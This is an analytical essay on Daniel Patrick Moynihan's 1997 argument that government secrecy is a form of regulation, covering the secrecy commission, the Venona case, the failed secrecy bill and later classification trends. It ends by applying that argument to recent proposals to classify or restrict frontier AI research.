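# Moynihan's view of secrecy as regulation, and secrecy about frontier AI

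## The 1997 argument that secrecy is a form of regulation

Secrecy as regulation is the view that a government's secrecy rules are a form of regulation, like its rules on wages or food labels, except that they limit what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Daniel Patrick Moynihan (1927–2003), a Democratic senator from New York who had earlier taught at Harvard and served as US ambassador to the United Nations, argued for this view in 1997 as chairman of a federal commission on secrecy. He argued for it again in a political science article, *Secrecy as Government Regulation* (1997), and made it the central theme of a history, *Secrecy: The American Experience* (Yale University Press, 1998).

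Congress had set up the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997) to investigate "all matters in any way related to" the rules on classified information and security clearances. The president and the leaders of both parties in Congress chose its twelve members, who included the conservative Republican senator Jesse Helms, the Democratic representative Lee Hamilton, the political scientist Samuel Huntington and John Deutch, who had just stepped down as head of the CIA. They reported unanimously on March 3, 1997. Congress had ordered such an inquiry by statute only once before, and that commission, under the lawyer Loyd Wright, had finished forty years earlier. The 1997 report is hard to dismiss as a complaint from outsiders, because its signers included people who had needed to keep secrets themselves.

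### How classification works

An American official who classifies information declares that its disclosure could harm national security, then picks one of three levels based on the severity of the harm: Confidential for "damage," Secret for "serious damage," and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage." These definitions leave much to the official's judgment. According to *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of the Moynihan Commission's report, 71 percent of classified information was Secret, the middle level.

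Original classification means deciding for the first time that something is secret, and it requires written authority. About 5,300 people held that authority in 1995, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. Derivative classification means marking a new document secret because it draws on classified material, or because a classification guide (an agency's instructions on what to mark, and at what level) requires it. Almost anyone with a security clearance could do this, which meant about two million people in government and another million in private industry. Derivative marking accounted for 94 percent of all classification actions. The Commission found that many of the people doing it did not realize they were classifying anything.

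Much of the real rule-making therefore happened in the guides. Agencies had thousands of them, some hundreds of pages long, and they sometimes contradicted one another. Many of the guides were classified, so the government was keeping rules secret as well as facts, such as the range of a missile.

Presidents had set the main rules for classification, through six executive orders since 1951. A new order usually followed when the White House changed parties, and officials who disliked one sometimes waited for the next. Congress had legislated in detail only for Restricted Data, the nuclear weapons information that is secret from the moment anyone produces it, without an official having to classify it. It had also told the head of the CIA, in a few words of a 1947 law, to protect intelligence "sources and methods." The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy suggested in its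 opening chapter that "secrecy by regulation" was a more accurate name for the rest than government secrecy. The report's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* describes federal secrets outside the nuclear field as "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret."

### From Weber to the Federal Register

Moynihan began with the German sociologist Max Weber, who held that every bureaucracy tries to keep its knowledge and intentions secret because outsiders cannot easily criticize what they cannot see. Some of this secrecy serves a purpose, but Weber thought the habit went far beyond it. Moynihan's *Secrecy* (1997), the historical appendix to the report, includes Weber's remark that the official secret is "the specific invention of bureaucracy." If Weber was right, a large secrecy system can develop without a plot or even a serious enemy, because agencies will build one unless somebody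 stops them.

Moynihan took his definition of secrecy from a fellow sociologist, Edward Shils, author of *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956). Shils defined secrecy as "the compulsory withholding of knowledge, reinforced by the prospect of ..." Privacy, by contrast, is voluntary withholding. By this definition, secrecy already has the elements of a regulation, a command and a penalty for disobeying it.

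Secrecy differs from most regulation because it governs what citizens may know rather than how they behave. A government has good reason to publicize rules about conduct, since people cannot obey a speed limit they have never heard of. A secrecy rule, however, affects citizens whether or not they have heard of it. For this reason Moynihan, in the *Chairman's Foreword* to the report, called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation, under which "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated."

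Ordinary regulations were once hard to find too. In the early 1930s, new federal agencies issued rules with the force of law, and citizens often had no practical way to look them up. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), delivered to a Senate committee that May, Moynihan recalled how lawyers forced a change. Erwin Griswold of Harvard published an article in 1934 calling on the government to print its rules. Congress passed the Federal Register Act the next year, and the Register, a public gazette of new regulations, first appeared in 1936. Complaints about agency power continued, and in 1946 Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act. It required agencies to disclose their rules and to publish drafts for public response before making them final, a process called notice and comment. It also let people challenge the final rules in court.

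Secrecy went through no such reform. As Moynihan's appendix records, Congress exempted "any function of the United States requiring secrecy in the public interest" from the 1946 Act's duty to publish, and the attorney general's manual of 1947 left each agency to judge which of its functions those were. Congress also exempted military and foreign affairs functions from the Act's procedures for making rules. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 later gave the public a right to request government records and sue for them, but its first exemption covers properly classified material.

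This history suggests four questions to ask of any government rule, though Moynihan never listed them himself. Has the government published it? Does it rest on a statute? Could the public comment before it took effect? Can anyone challenge it? Each question concerns a feature that ordinary regulation had by 1946 and that classification mostly lacked half a century later.

| | Ordinary federal regulation | Classification in 1997 |
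|---|---|---|
| Published? | Yes, in the Federal Register | The executive order, yes; many classification guides, no |
| Based on statute? | Generally | Only for nuclear information and, thinly, for intelligence sources and methods |
| Open to comment? | Yes, through notice and comment | Somewhat, before the orders of 1978 and 1995 |
| Open to challenge? | Yes, in court | In part: a requester can sue for a particular record |

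The right-hand column is less bleak than Moynihan's rhetoric. Presidents published their classification orders in the Federal Register, so anyone who read the 1995 order knew that a secrecy regime existed, but could not learn how officials were applying it or to what. The whole Commission endorsed more careful wording in the *Summary*, which says the public "cannot know the extent or the content of the regulation." That claim is correct, and it also explains why the right to sue is less useful than it looks, since a person has to suspect that a record exists before asking for it. The Commission proposed a statute that would have changed the first three answers.

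### What secrecy costs, and who pays

Calling secrecy a form of regulation was meant to change how officials classified information. Regulators can expect to be asked whether a rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Classifiers in 1997 had to consider only the damage that disclosure might do, and the Commission wanted them to weigh the drawbacks of secrecy as well.

Moynihan described this harm with two comparisons to markets. In the first, a free market is the ideal. Buyers and sellers decide well when information moves freely and worse when it doesn't, and he thought the same was true of governments. In the second, agencies inside the government treat secrets as assets and won't share one without getting something back, perhaps another secret or a seat at a meeting. "The Government becomes a market," Moynihan wrote, and a bad one, where trading is slow and costly and nobody knows the true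 price of anything. The second comparison is more useful because it explains how secrecy can hurt even officials who hold every clearance they need, since a colleague may have the information and not share it.

At least one solid example supports the Commission's claim about poorly informed decisions. Since 1995, intelligence agencies had moved an estimated 95 percent of the imagery from one class of sensors out of a highly restricted compartment and down to the Secret level. The Commission noted that the military could then use far more of the imagery, because relatively few soldiers held clearances above Secret.

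On science, the argument relied mainly on a Pentagon task force under the physicist Frederick Seitz, which reported in 1970. Its members thought classified technical information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and more likely to become known to others in about one, through independent discovery or spying. They concluded that more careful classification could cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 percent. They wrote that the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, even if it acted alone, but they judged this impractical and recommended automatic declassification schedules instead. Their reasoning depends on how fast rivals catch up. If a secret would last only a year anyway, classifying it brings little benefit and slows the country's own researchers throughout that time.

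The evidence on public distrust is weaker. Moynihan cited polls on the assassination of President Kennedy. In 1966, 36 percent of respondents accepted that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone, and by 1978 only 18 percent thought the assassination was the act of one man. Secrecy surely fed such suspicions, but Watergate and most of the Vietnam War happened between the two polls, and the figures don't separate the effect of withheld documents from the effect of officials' lying.

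The last problem won over defenders of secrecy. The Commission held that the country could protect its important secrets better if it had fewer secrets overall. Guards, safes and background checks cost money, and spending it on trivial secrets leaves less for important ones. People also stop respecting a stamp they see on everything. A Defense Department committee complained in 1956 that the mass of classified paper bred a "casual attitude" toward it. Justice Potter Stewart argued that when everything is classified, nothing is. He was writing in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

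This argument is persuasive about carelessness and budgets, but less so about leaks. The Commission itself said that senior officials leaked mainly to win policy fights, and they would still have that motive if there were fewer secrets. Classifying less information might even make each leak more valuable.

The Commission put the cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion for 1995, but this total is uncertain. About $2.7 billion of it covered federal agencies except the CIA, which did not report its costs in unclassified form. The other $2.9 billion was an estimate for private industry based on 23 companies. A 1989 industry survey had extrapolated from 14 firms and arrived at $13.8 billion. None of these figures includes the harm from bad decisions or delayed discoveries, which the Commission thought nearly impossible to measure. If Moynihan was right, that harm is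 greater than the money spent on protection.

Officials took an estimated 3.6 million classification actions in 1995. At the Top Secret level, they made 21,871 original designations and 374,244 derivative ones. Moynihan told the Senate that this meant roughly 400,000 new secrets in a single year, any one of which would supposedly cause exceptionally grave damage if disclosed. That overstates the number of new secrets, because a derivative designation usually marks a new document that repeats an old secret, and one fact about a satellite could account for thousands of them. The number of new Top Secret decisions was closer to 22,000, which is still startling for a category that officials are meant to reserve for the gravest harm. The 374,244 derivative designations remain a fair measure of how much paper officials classified.

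### Venona

Moynihan's favorite case was Venona, the code name for more than 2,900 Soviet diplomatic telegrams of the 1940s and for the American effort to read them. US Army codebreakers broke the first message in December 1946. The cables described Soviet espionage in Washington and at Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was built. The Army shared its findings with the FBI, which kept most of them in the director's vault. The CIA heard about the project only in 1952, and the National Security Agency did not begin releasing the decrypted cables until July 1995.

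The Soviet Union had known about the Venona project for decades. William Weisband, an Army cipher clerk, told Moscow about it in 1948, and Kim Philby, a Soviet spy inside British intelligence, was receiving summaries by 1949. "Only the American public was denied this information," Moynihan wrote. Meanwhile, Americans argued bitterly over whether Alger Hiss and the Rosenbergs had been spies, and Senator Joseph McCarthy accused many people who were not spies. The government held evidence that could have narrowed the argument.

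He also made a more dramatic claim, that the bureaucracy had kept the secret from President Truman. He stated it as fact in the foreword but wrote in the appendix only that it "would appear" so. The official history, by Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, was more cautious still, saying that either nobody briefed Truman or he did not grasp what the briefing meant. Steven Aftergood, reviewing the book in *The Perils of Keeping Secrets* (1999), noted in a one-sentence parenthesis that some Venona information did reach the president, but did not say what Truman received or when. This rules out the unqualified claim, though Truman may still have seen conclusions without learning how good the evidence was. He also had reason to be skeptical of such material. In a letter of May 1946, meant for the president's circle, the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had listed Hiss as part of a Soviet spy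 ring along with Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, whose name at the top made the whole list look absurd.

The complaint about the public does not depend on Truman, but it is weaker for 1950 than for later decades. Aftergood saw no valid security reason for withholding the evidence once Moscow knew of the project. Moynihan's own appendix gives one, which is that the Soviets knew Americans were reading their messages but could not tell which messages, or how many. Moynihan also conceded that publication would have named people whom no jury had convicted, some of them innocent, and that many Americans would have dismissed the cables as forgeries. Benson and Warner thought continued secrecy "not illogical" in the middle of the Korean War. These reasons are strong for 1950, much weaker for 1970, and hardly apply to 1990, yet still nobody released the cables. Venona is therefore better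 evidence that secrecy continues after the reasons for it are gone than that the first decision to keep the secret was wrong.

### The survey that nobody hid

The second case is the Bay of Pigs landing of April 1961, in which a force backed by the United States tried and failed to set off an uprising against Fidel Castro. In the spring of 1960, Lloyd Free of the Institute for International Social Research in Princeton had surveyed a thousand Cubans, asking them to rate their well-being at the time, five years earlier, and as they expected it to be five years later. They were hopeful about the future, and their main fear was the return of the previous dictator, Fulgencio Batista. Free concluded that Cubans were "unlikely to shift their present overwhelming allegiance to Fidel Castro."

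The survey's results were public. US government agencies received them, and the Cuban embassy requested ten copies. Moynihan concluded that the survey might have had more influence if someone had classified it, because officials who work with secrets come to disregard information that isn't secret.

This is at best indirect evidence that secrecy does harm, because nobody withheld anything. Moynihan's conclusion holds only if the planners saw the survey and discounted it because it was not classified, and he offered no evidence that they did. They may never have seen it, or they may have disliked its findings. Opinion could also have changed in the year after the survey, since the country was in a revolution. Hadley Cantril, Free's colleague, called the fiasco predictable, but he published that judgment in 1967, years after the event.

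The same facts support a better argument, though Moynihan did not make it. Because the government planned the invasion in secret, Free and Cantril could not press their findings on the planners, and no outside specialist on Cuba could point out that the plan depended on an uprising that the survey data made unlikely. On this reading, secrecy did real harm by keeping people from applying a public survey to the invasion plan, and publishing more surveys would not have helped.

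Moynihan ran into the same difficulty with the largest failure he discussed, the US government's long overestimate of the Soviet economy. He blamed it partly on secrecy, since outside critics could not see enough of the analysis. But he also wrote that secrecy was "not to be overblamed," because the CIA had made its estimates public as early as 1959 and economists in general had failed to see the stagnation. In 1976 Murray Feshbach of the Census Bureau published findings that Soviet men's life expectancy was falling. Feshbach had worked from the Soviet census, and Moynihan suspected that this was why so few people in government were interested.

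## The proposed secrecy law, its critics and what followed

The Commission wanted Congress to pass a short law setting principles for the changing executive orders on secrecy, while the president went on running the system from day to day. The first of the draft's six sections kept the interests of national security as the ground for classifying anything. The other five addressed particular faults.

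### What the draft would have changed

Section 2 left it to the president to decide which kinds of information national security covered. It also required the president to publish the classification program and any revisions in the Federal Register and to take public comments. Agency officials had written most of the earlier orders in closed meetings. One senior official who had taken part told Congress in 1982 that the agencies contained "no institutional advocates for reform." The newer Security Policy Board met in rooms that people without clearances could not enter. President Clinton's 1995 order had also set up a seven-member council to bring in outside advice, but the Moynihan Commission found that all the seats were still empty a year and a half later.

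A statute would also have been harder to wait out than an order. When staff of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy looked through about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency in September 1996, nearly every intelligence report still carried a marking that the 1995 order had abolished. Agency officials had put off reprogramming their computers because it was expensive and they expected more changes.

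Section 3 told officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure against the need for protection, and not to classify in cases of "significant doubt." Clinton's order already contained the doubt rule, but President Reagan's order had said for over a decade that information in the eligible categories "shall be classified," and a future president could have gone back to that. The weighing requirement was new, but it is uncertain whether it would have changed much, because it did nothing about incentives. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, attributes overclassification partly to fear of repercussions for failing to protect information, the ease of classifying, and the lack of accountability for classifying wrongly. The Commission had answers to these problems, such as written reasons, named classifiers and performance ratings, but left them out of the draft law.

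Under Section 4, a secret would lapse after ten years unless the agency recertified it based on a current assessment of the risk. After 30 years it would lapse unless release would demonstrably harm a person or ongoing government activities. This was the remedy for cases like Venona, where officials had a good reason for secrecy at the start but never had to justify it again.

Under Section 5, nothing in the proposed law would have authorized withholding information from Congress. Some Pentagon programs were so sensitive that officials told only a few members of Congress about them, and only orally. Section 5 would have given this practice no new support, but it would not have ended it.

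Section 6 created a National Declassification Center to coordinate declassification, which each agency had been doing in its own way. *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1998), the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' report on the bill that grew out of the draft, states that 1.5 billion pages at least 25 years old were still classified even after the administration had released about 400 million.

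### Which mistake is worse

Larry Combest, a Texas Republican and the Commission's vice chairman, signed the report and helped introduce the House version of the bill, but he also wrote the most serious objection to the report's general direction. In his foreword to the report, *Protecting National Security Secrets in a "Culture of Openness"*, Combest agreed that secrecy is a form of regulation and that officials classified too much. But he argued that some regulation is necessary, and he put national defense first among the reasons for having a government at all. He wrote that if the system had to lean one way, it should "err on the side of secrecy," whereas Section 3 leaned toward openness.

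The best reason for Combest's preference is the "irreparable harm" he warned of, since a government can release a document later but can't take back one it has released. This argument works only if somebody looks at the document again, and judging by the billion and a half old pages, mostly nobody did. One can accept Combest's rule for the first decision and the Commission's time limits for later ones.

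He also worried that releasing papers in bulk could let a hostile intelligence service piece together thousands of individually harmless documents and work out how American agencies operated, or even who their sources were. He preferred to release papers on subjects of public or historical importance. That would be safer and cheaper, but officials would choose which subjects mattered, and nobody outside would ask for papers on a subject they didn't know about.

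### Judging secrets from outside

Reviewing Moynihan's book in National Review's *D.C. Confidential* (1998), the writer Claire Berlinski argued that nobody can say whether large-scale secrecy is still necessary "without knowing what secrets we are talking about." She hoped that anyone who could rebut Moynihan by citing a vital secret would keep quiet.

This is a fair point against most commentators, but the Commission had read classified documents. At one intelligence agency it found a Confidential memo inviting employees' families to a "family day." The person who signed it was under cover, and leaving out the name would have made the memo unclassified. Other people with access reached similar conclusions. In the report's foreword, Moynihan quoted Senator John Kerry, who had reviewed thousands of classified documents on prisoners of war and missing soldiers and thought at most a couple of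 hundred pages still mattered. The National Security Archive, a research group that requests and publishes government records, reports that Tom Kean, who led the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, said three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified.

But insiders did not all agree. The Information Security Oversight Office, the small federal office that monitors classification, reviewed nearly 11,000 documents for its 1992 report. It judged that 1.5 percent should not have been classified and another 1.7 percent were questionable. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. Both had seen the material, so access alone cannot settle how much was overclassified. They may have been asking different questions. A reviewer who checks documents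 against the rules would probably pass the family day memo, since it contained a protected name, while a reviewer who asks whether the secrecy was worth having would not. Berlinski's objection therefore rules out any exact figure for overclassification, including the low figures from the Commission's critics, but it does not show that overclassification is impossible to detect.

### How the bill failed

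Moynihan and Jesse Helms introduced the bill on May 7, 1997, and Combest and Lee Hamilton introduced its companion in the House the same day. Relyea (1998), in *Managing Secrecy*, a study for Congress, described it as the first attempt at a statutory mandate for classification. The U.S. Senate's *Government Secrecy Act of 1997* (1997) followed the Commission's draft, with additions. Agencies as well as the president would have to take comments on their rules, and officials would have to justify each original classification in writing and in detail. The bill would also amend the Freedom of Information Act so that its exemption for secrets covered information properly classified under the new law or, for secrets that predated the law, under an executive order.

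The House version soon stalled, and ProPublica's *H.R.1546* page lists its last major action on May 20, 1997. In the Senate, Fred Thompson and Susan Collins offered a substitute in June 1998. It replaced the declassification center with an oversight office close to the president, as a historians' newsletter reposted by Young (1998) reported. Agencies would have to publish their final rules but would no longer have to take comments on them. The substitute kept the weighing test but made it stricter, letting officials classify information only if the harm to national security outweighed the public interest in disclosure. No committee member voted against the substitute.

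The bill then failed because of the weighing test. On September 17, 1998, Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, wrote to Hamilton that Congress had to remove the test. The committee had tried to rule out new lawsuits, but it admitted that people suing under the Freedom of Information Act could ask a judge whether an official had weighed the interests properly. Berger saw this as an intrusion on the president's constitutional authority. He also called the ten-year limit unworkable because officials were setting longer terms in more than half of their original decisions.

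In *Government Secrecy Reform Act*, a Senate speech that October, Moynihan (1998) complained that the administration had not asked for this change before. John Podesta, a deputy chief of staff in the same White House, had signed the Commission's report. Hamilton wrote that removing the test would amount to "gutting the bill," and that reform was "dead in the current Congress." The Senate Intelligence Committee never took up the bill.

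Berger's position had some legal support, because the Supreme Court had held that the power to classify comes mainly from the president's role as commander in chief. But Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and on the Kennedy assassination files, and the Commission saw no sign that either law had stopped presidents from protecting what they needed to. Three advocates of openness, Kate Martin, Steven Aftergood and Thomas Blanton, added in a joint letter that no federal court would ever release a secret over an agency head's objection. They thought lawsuits were valuable because they made agencies defend themselves. The CIA had released the total intelligence budget in 1997 only when a lawsuit required it to justify withholding the figure.

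The administration's first objection was to the ability to challenge a decision, the last of the four features that ordinary regulation had and classification lacked.

### Lawsuits, orders and a board

Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, had supported the bill but doubted that legislation was the best hope. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology the following spring, he pointed out that the large release of old records had come from Clinton's 1995 order, and that Congress had voted in 1998 to suspend the program temporarily. Majorities in both chambers had also opposed publishing the intelligence budget. A statute did not guarantee results either, since hundreds of millions of pages had piled up even though the Atomic Energy Act had long required "continuous" review of nuclear secrets. He credited public interest groups, which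 had sued or threatened to sue to win several of the disclosures that Moynihan's book mentions in passing, including the Venona cables.

Aftergood was right about the Congress of the 1990s, but he contrasts lawsuits and statutes too sharply. Those lawsuits depended on the Freedom of Information Act, and judges could examine classification because Congress gave them that power in 1974, overriding President Ford's veto. His evidence shows that a law is most useful when it gives outsiders something they can enforce. The White House would not accept the part of Moynihan's bill that did this.

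Later reforms mostly left that part out. In a 2000 law, Congress created the Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that can recommend releases but cannot order them. The board cites that law as the basis for its annual reports (Public Interest Declassification Board, 2025). It still had nine members when it issued its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) in May 2026.

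President Barack Obama established the declassification center through Executive Order 13526, signed on December 29, 2009, and placed it in the National Archives, where the Commission had wanted it. Under the order, officials should not classify information if there is significant doubt about the need to do so, but this provision gives nobody a right to sue. The order does not require officials to weigh the public benefit of disclosure when they classify. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Annual Report to the President* for 2022 still listed it as the governing order, although the White House had changed parties twice by then. Classification rules had become more stable without a statute, though any president could still replace them.

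### How much is secret now

Officials made 105,163 original classification decisions and 5.7 million derivative ones in 1996. In fiscal 2014 they made 46,800 original decisions and 77.5 million derivative ones, according to Price (2015), in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)*. Officials were creating fewer new secrets but marking almost fourteen times as many documents. Electronic records probably explain much of the increase, since a busy office can mark many e-mails in a day, but these figures alone cannot show how much.

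More recent counts are hard to find. In a September 2018 memo listed by the Federation of American Scientists, the oversight office suspended its collection of classification statistics. Press coverage suggests that the volume is still rising. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described a system meant to help the Defense Department manage its "growing volume of classified material."

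The oversight office put the yearly cost to the government at over $18.39 billion in its report for fiscal 2017, which infoDOCKET summarized. The estimate for 1995 was $5.6 billion, but it left out the CIA, and inflation accounts for part of the difference. The office kept collecting cost data and published its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* in August 2025. ClearanceJobs, a trade site for people with security clearances, warned that the recent cost figures were volatile.

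### A machine-learning test

Four researchers from history and computer science, including the historian Matthew Connelly, studied the system another way in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016). They cited the Commission's view of secrecy as regulation and noted that nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. They took nearly a million State Department cables from 1973 to 1978 and trained a combination of seven algorithms to predict each cable's original marking from details such as its text, subject, sender and recipient. The algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables, with false positives under 11 percent.

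Officials had therefore been fairly consistent, at least in one department and one decade, but not necessarily right. The algorithms were trained on what officials had classified, not on what would have done harm, so they would reproduce any habit of overclassifying. Among the unclassified cables that the algorithms predicted would be secret, Souza and colleagues found hundreds that were wrongly marked in the database. They also found reports that experts with clearances considered highly sensitive for the time, including one on what an informant had told diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. The researchers proposed software that would suggest a marking and let officials override it. This might catch careless mistakes, but it would also perpetuate old classification habits.

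### Secret facts and secret rules

All of these counts treat secrets as documents. Legal scholars have since distinguished secret facts, such as the range of a missile, from secret rules, which are binding standards whose text the government withholds, such as a classified marking guide. Dakota Rudesill, in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015), and Elizabeth Goitein, in *The New Era of Secret Law* (2016), treated secret rules as a separate problem because citizens who cannot read a law cannot contest it or ask their representatives to change it. David Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy* (2010), drew a related distinction between shallow secrets, which the public knows are being kept from it, and deep secrets, whose existence it does not suspect.

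Moynihan's wording doesn't distinguish secret facts from the rules that make them secret. "And the citizen does not know what may not be known," he told the Senate in 1998. This could mean that citizens don't know a missile's range, or that they don't know a rule forbids them to learn it. He could move between these meanings because he treated each secret as a regulation, so that hiding any fact also hid the "content" of a regulation. But a government can announce that missile ranges are secret without publishing the ranges.

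Moynihan's bill would have made public the president's classification categories and the agencies' general standards. But the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs accepted that the detailed guidance for derivative classification "may itself be treated as classified," so many of the rules that officials used every day could have stayed secret. The committee also ruled out court review of that guidance.

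There is a real reason to keep such guides secret, because publishing a list of a weapon's sensitive features shows an enemy where to look and can give away part of the secret. This is a stronger reason to withhold particular passages than whole guides. It also applies mainly to instructions for officials, who can read the guides they have to follow, but a company or a private citizen can't comply with a rule without being told what it requires.

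## Proposals to classify or restrict AI research

Few if any of the people who propose classifying AI research cite Moynihan or the 1997 Commission. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold 2025) mentions neither, although Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist who wrote a book on the failures of US open government laws. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal analysis of how the government could restrict AI models and research, does not mention them either. The machine-learning study of State Department cables did cite the Commission, but it dealt with how officials classify documents. Judging the AI proposals by Moynihan's argument therefore applies a standard that their proponents did not adopt.

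### The case for secrecy

Training a frontier model takes many expensive chips, but anyone who copies the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without repeating the training. A training method can also be worth stealing, because it may let a rival build a similar model with fewer chips. It can be short enough for an engineer to remember.

Publication can't be undone. Larry Combest's worry about irreparable harm applies more strongly to AI than to most of the papers the Commission looked at, because a rival can put a published model to work but can only read an old diplomatic cable. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but it can't cut off someone who has a copy of the weights.

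Arnold adds that foreign spies are already after this material. He cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI. The report described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000 and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power its hardware consumes. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that the government require laboratories to disclose their safety tests. Arnold thinks disclosure is valuable but points out that it does not prevent theft.

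He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose safety information but keep their weights and new algorithms secret under government rules. For the riskiest models, the government would audit the data centers, vet the staff and treat both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would assign each model to a group.

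Arnold has considered the harm that excessive secrecy does and has written about it at length. Most of his evidence, though, shows that laboratories guard their secrets badly. That is a good reason for the government to require better locks and background checks, which it could do without making it a crime for a university scientist to publish a similar idea.

Barnett and Scher (2025) also want secrecy, but unlike Arnold, who wants the United States to develop advanced AI before China does, they consider a race for American dominance highly dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they argue that governments and companies may have to restrict what researchers publish about training methods, so that terrorists and other rogue groups can't use them.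 They also ask whether tight security might backfire by hiding a project from other countries. That is a serious problem for their plan, since no government will keep to a halt for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same.

### What courts might allow

Mark and Scher's model for classifying research is the Atomic Energy Act, the 1946 law that created Restricted Data. Congress rewrote it in 1954 so that private industry could use nuclear research for civilian power, but kept weapons design secret. In the AI version, Congress would authorize an agency to classify certain kinds of research, and anyone who published it would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets.

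Congress would have to pass a law before any agency could classify private AI research. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the statutes they administer. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency now has the authority to classify such research. They considered the Defense Production Act, which President Biden had invoked in an executive order on AI, but they think it is a risky basis for restricting information because it exists to secure supplies for national defense.

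The First Amendment is a harder obstacle. American courts presume that prior restraints, government orders that stop publication in advance, are unconstitutional. The problem would arise if the government went to court to stop a paper's publication, not if it only classified the paper. The government would then have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, a test that Mark and Scher take from the Pentagon Papers case. The test is a little less settled than they suggest, because the words come from Justice Stewart's separate opinion, in which he also warned against classifying everything. In its own brief opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden.

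The government did win such a case in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from interviews and public sources. The Atomic Energy Act expressly let the government ask for that order. No higher court ruled on the order, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject.

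Mark and Scher doubt that AI research would meet the same standard. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration that AI could be so destructive. Later evidence that a particular model is dangerous would help the government's case, but it might not justify suppressing a training method. Somebody would have to use the method to build a model and then misuse that model before any harm occurred, so the harm would be hard to call direct or immediate.

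In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to export his encryption program. Federal courts sided with him because people use source code to explain ideas to one another. Those rulings don't bind other courts, but Mark and Scher infer from them that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and teach. It may protect commercial research less than academic research, and it probably doesn't protect model weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn an idea. The government would therefore find it easier to restrict the release of a model than to suppress the method used to train it.

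Mark and Scher worry less about due process. When the government takes away something a person has a right to, courts weigh that person's interest, the risk of a mistaken decision and the government's own interest, and they usually expect notice, a hearing and an impartial decision maker. For classified research, Mark and Scher suggest following the declassification procedures of the 1954 Act, then move on to licensing. This leaves a gap, because the Act gives officials a standard for releasing information, but a scientist whose paper the government had just classified would want a quick hearing on whether the paper should have been classified.

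The paper concludes that a narrow classification law could survive in court if Congress clearly authorized it and officials used it only against direct, immediate and irreparable threats. It advises against blanket bans on research. It considers a requirement to license AI models before release more likely to survive, provided that the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify each refusal. MIRI's introduction to the paper (Mark 2025, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*) says the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis "a starting point for future work."

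One of their recommendations, that Congress exempt AI classification from notice and comment, conflicts directly with the 1997 argument. They want the exemption because ordinary rulemaking can involve two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and another 30 to 60 days for public comments. That delay is a problem in a field that changes this quickly. But the Administrative Procedure Act already lets agencies skip the comment period for good cause, as Mark and Scher explain, and an agency could issue an urgent rule first and take comments afterward. A permanent exemption would be a mistake, since many of the people best able to say that a rule is too broad work outside the government.

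### A cheaper way to train a model

Suppose a private laboratory finds a way to train a frontier model at a tenth of the usual cost. It used no government money and plans to publish the method.

Ordinary classification would not stop a private laboratory from publishing its own method. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that somebody produced for it. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, information under this system starts out open and becomes secret only when the government acts. Officials could classify their own study of the method and offer the laboratory a contract with secrecy rules, but the laboratory could turn the contract down.

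A Restricted Data law for AI would make a method secret as soon as researchers discovered it, before any official had heard of it. If the law copied the nuclear one, sharing the method with an uncleared colleague would be a crime when the researcher had reason to believe that someone would use it to injure the United States. The laboratory could presumably keep using the method, but only with cleared staff. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier development, and Barnett and Scher note that many employees of AI companies have substantial ties abroad. Vetting even a fraction of these people would take a long time.

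The law would be public, but researchers might struggle to find out what it covered. Congress defined the secret parts of nuclear science in a few lines, because bombs and bomb fuel are fairly distinct subjects. In AI, by contrast, the same improvement in training might help a company build a medical model, a chatbot or a cyberweapon. Scher deliberately leaves open which AI research a government should prohibit. If officials specified it in detailed guides, they might classify the guides too, as agencies have often done, and researchers would then have to obey secret rules.

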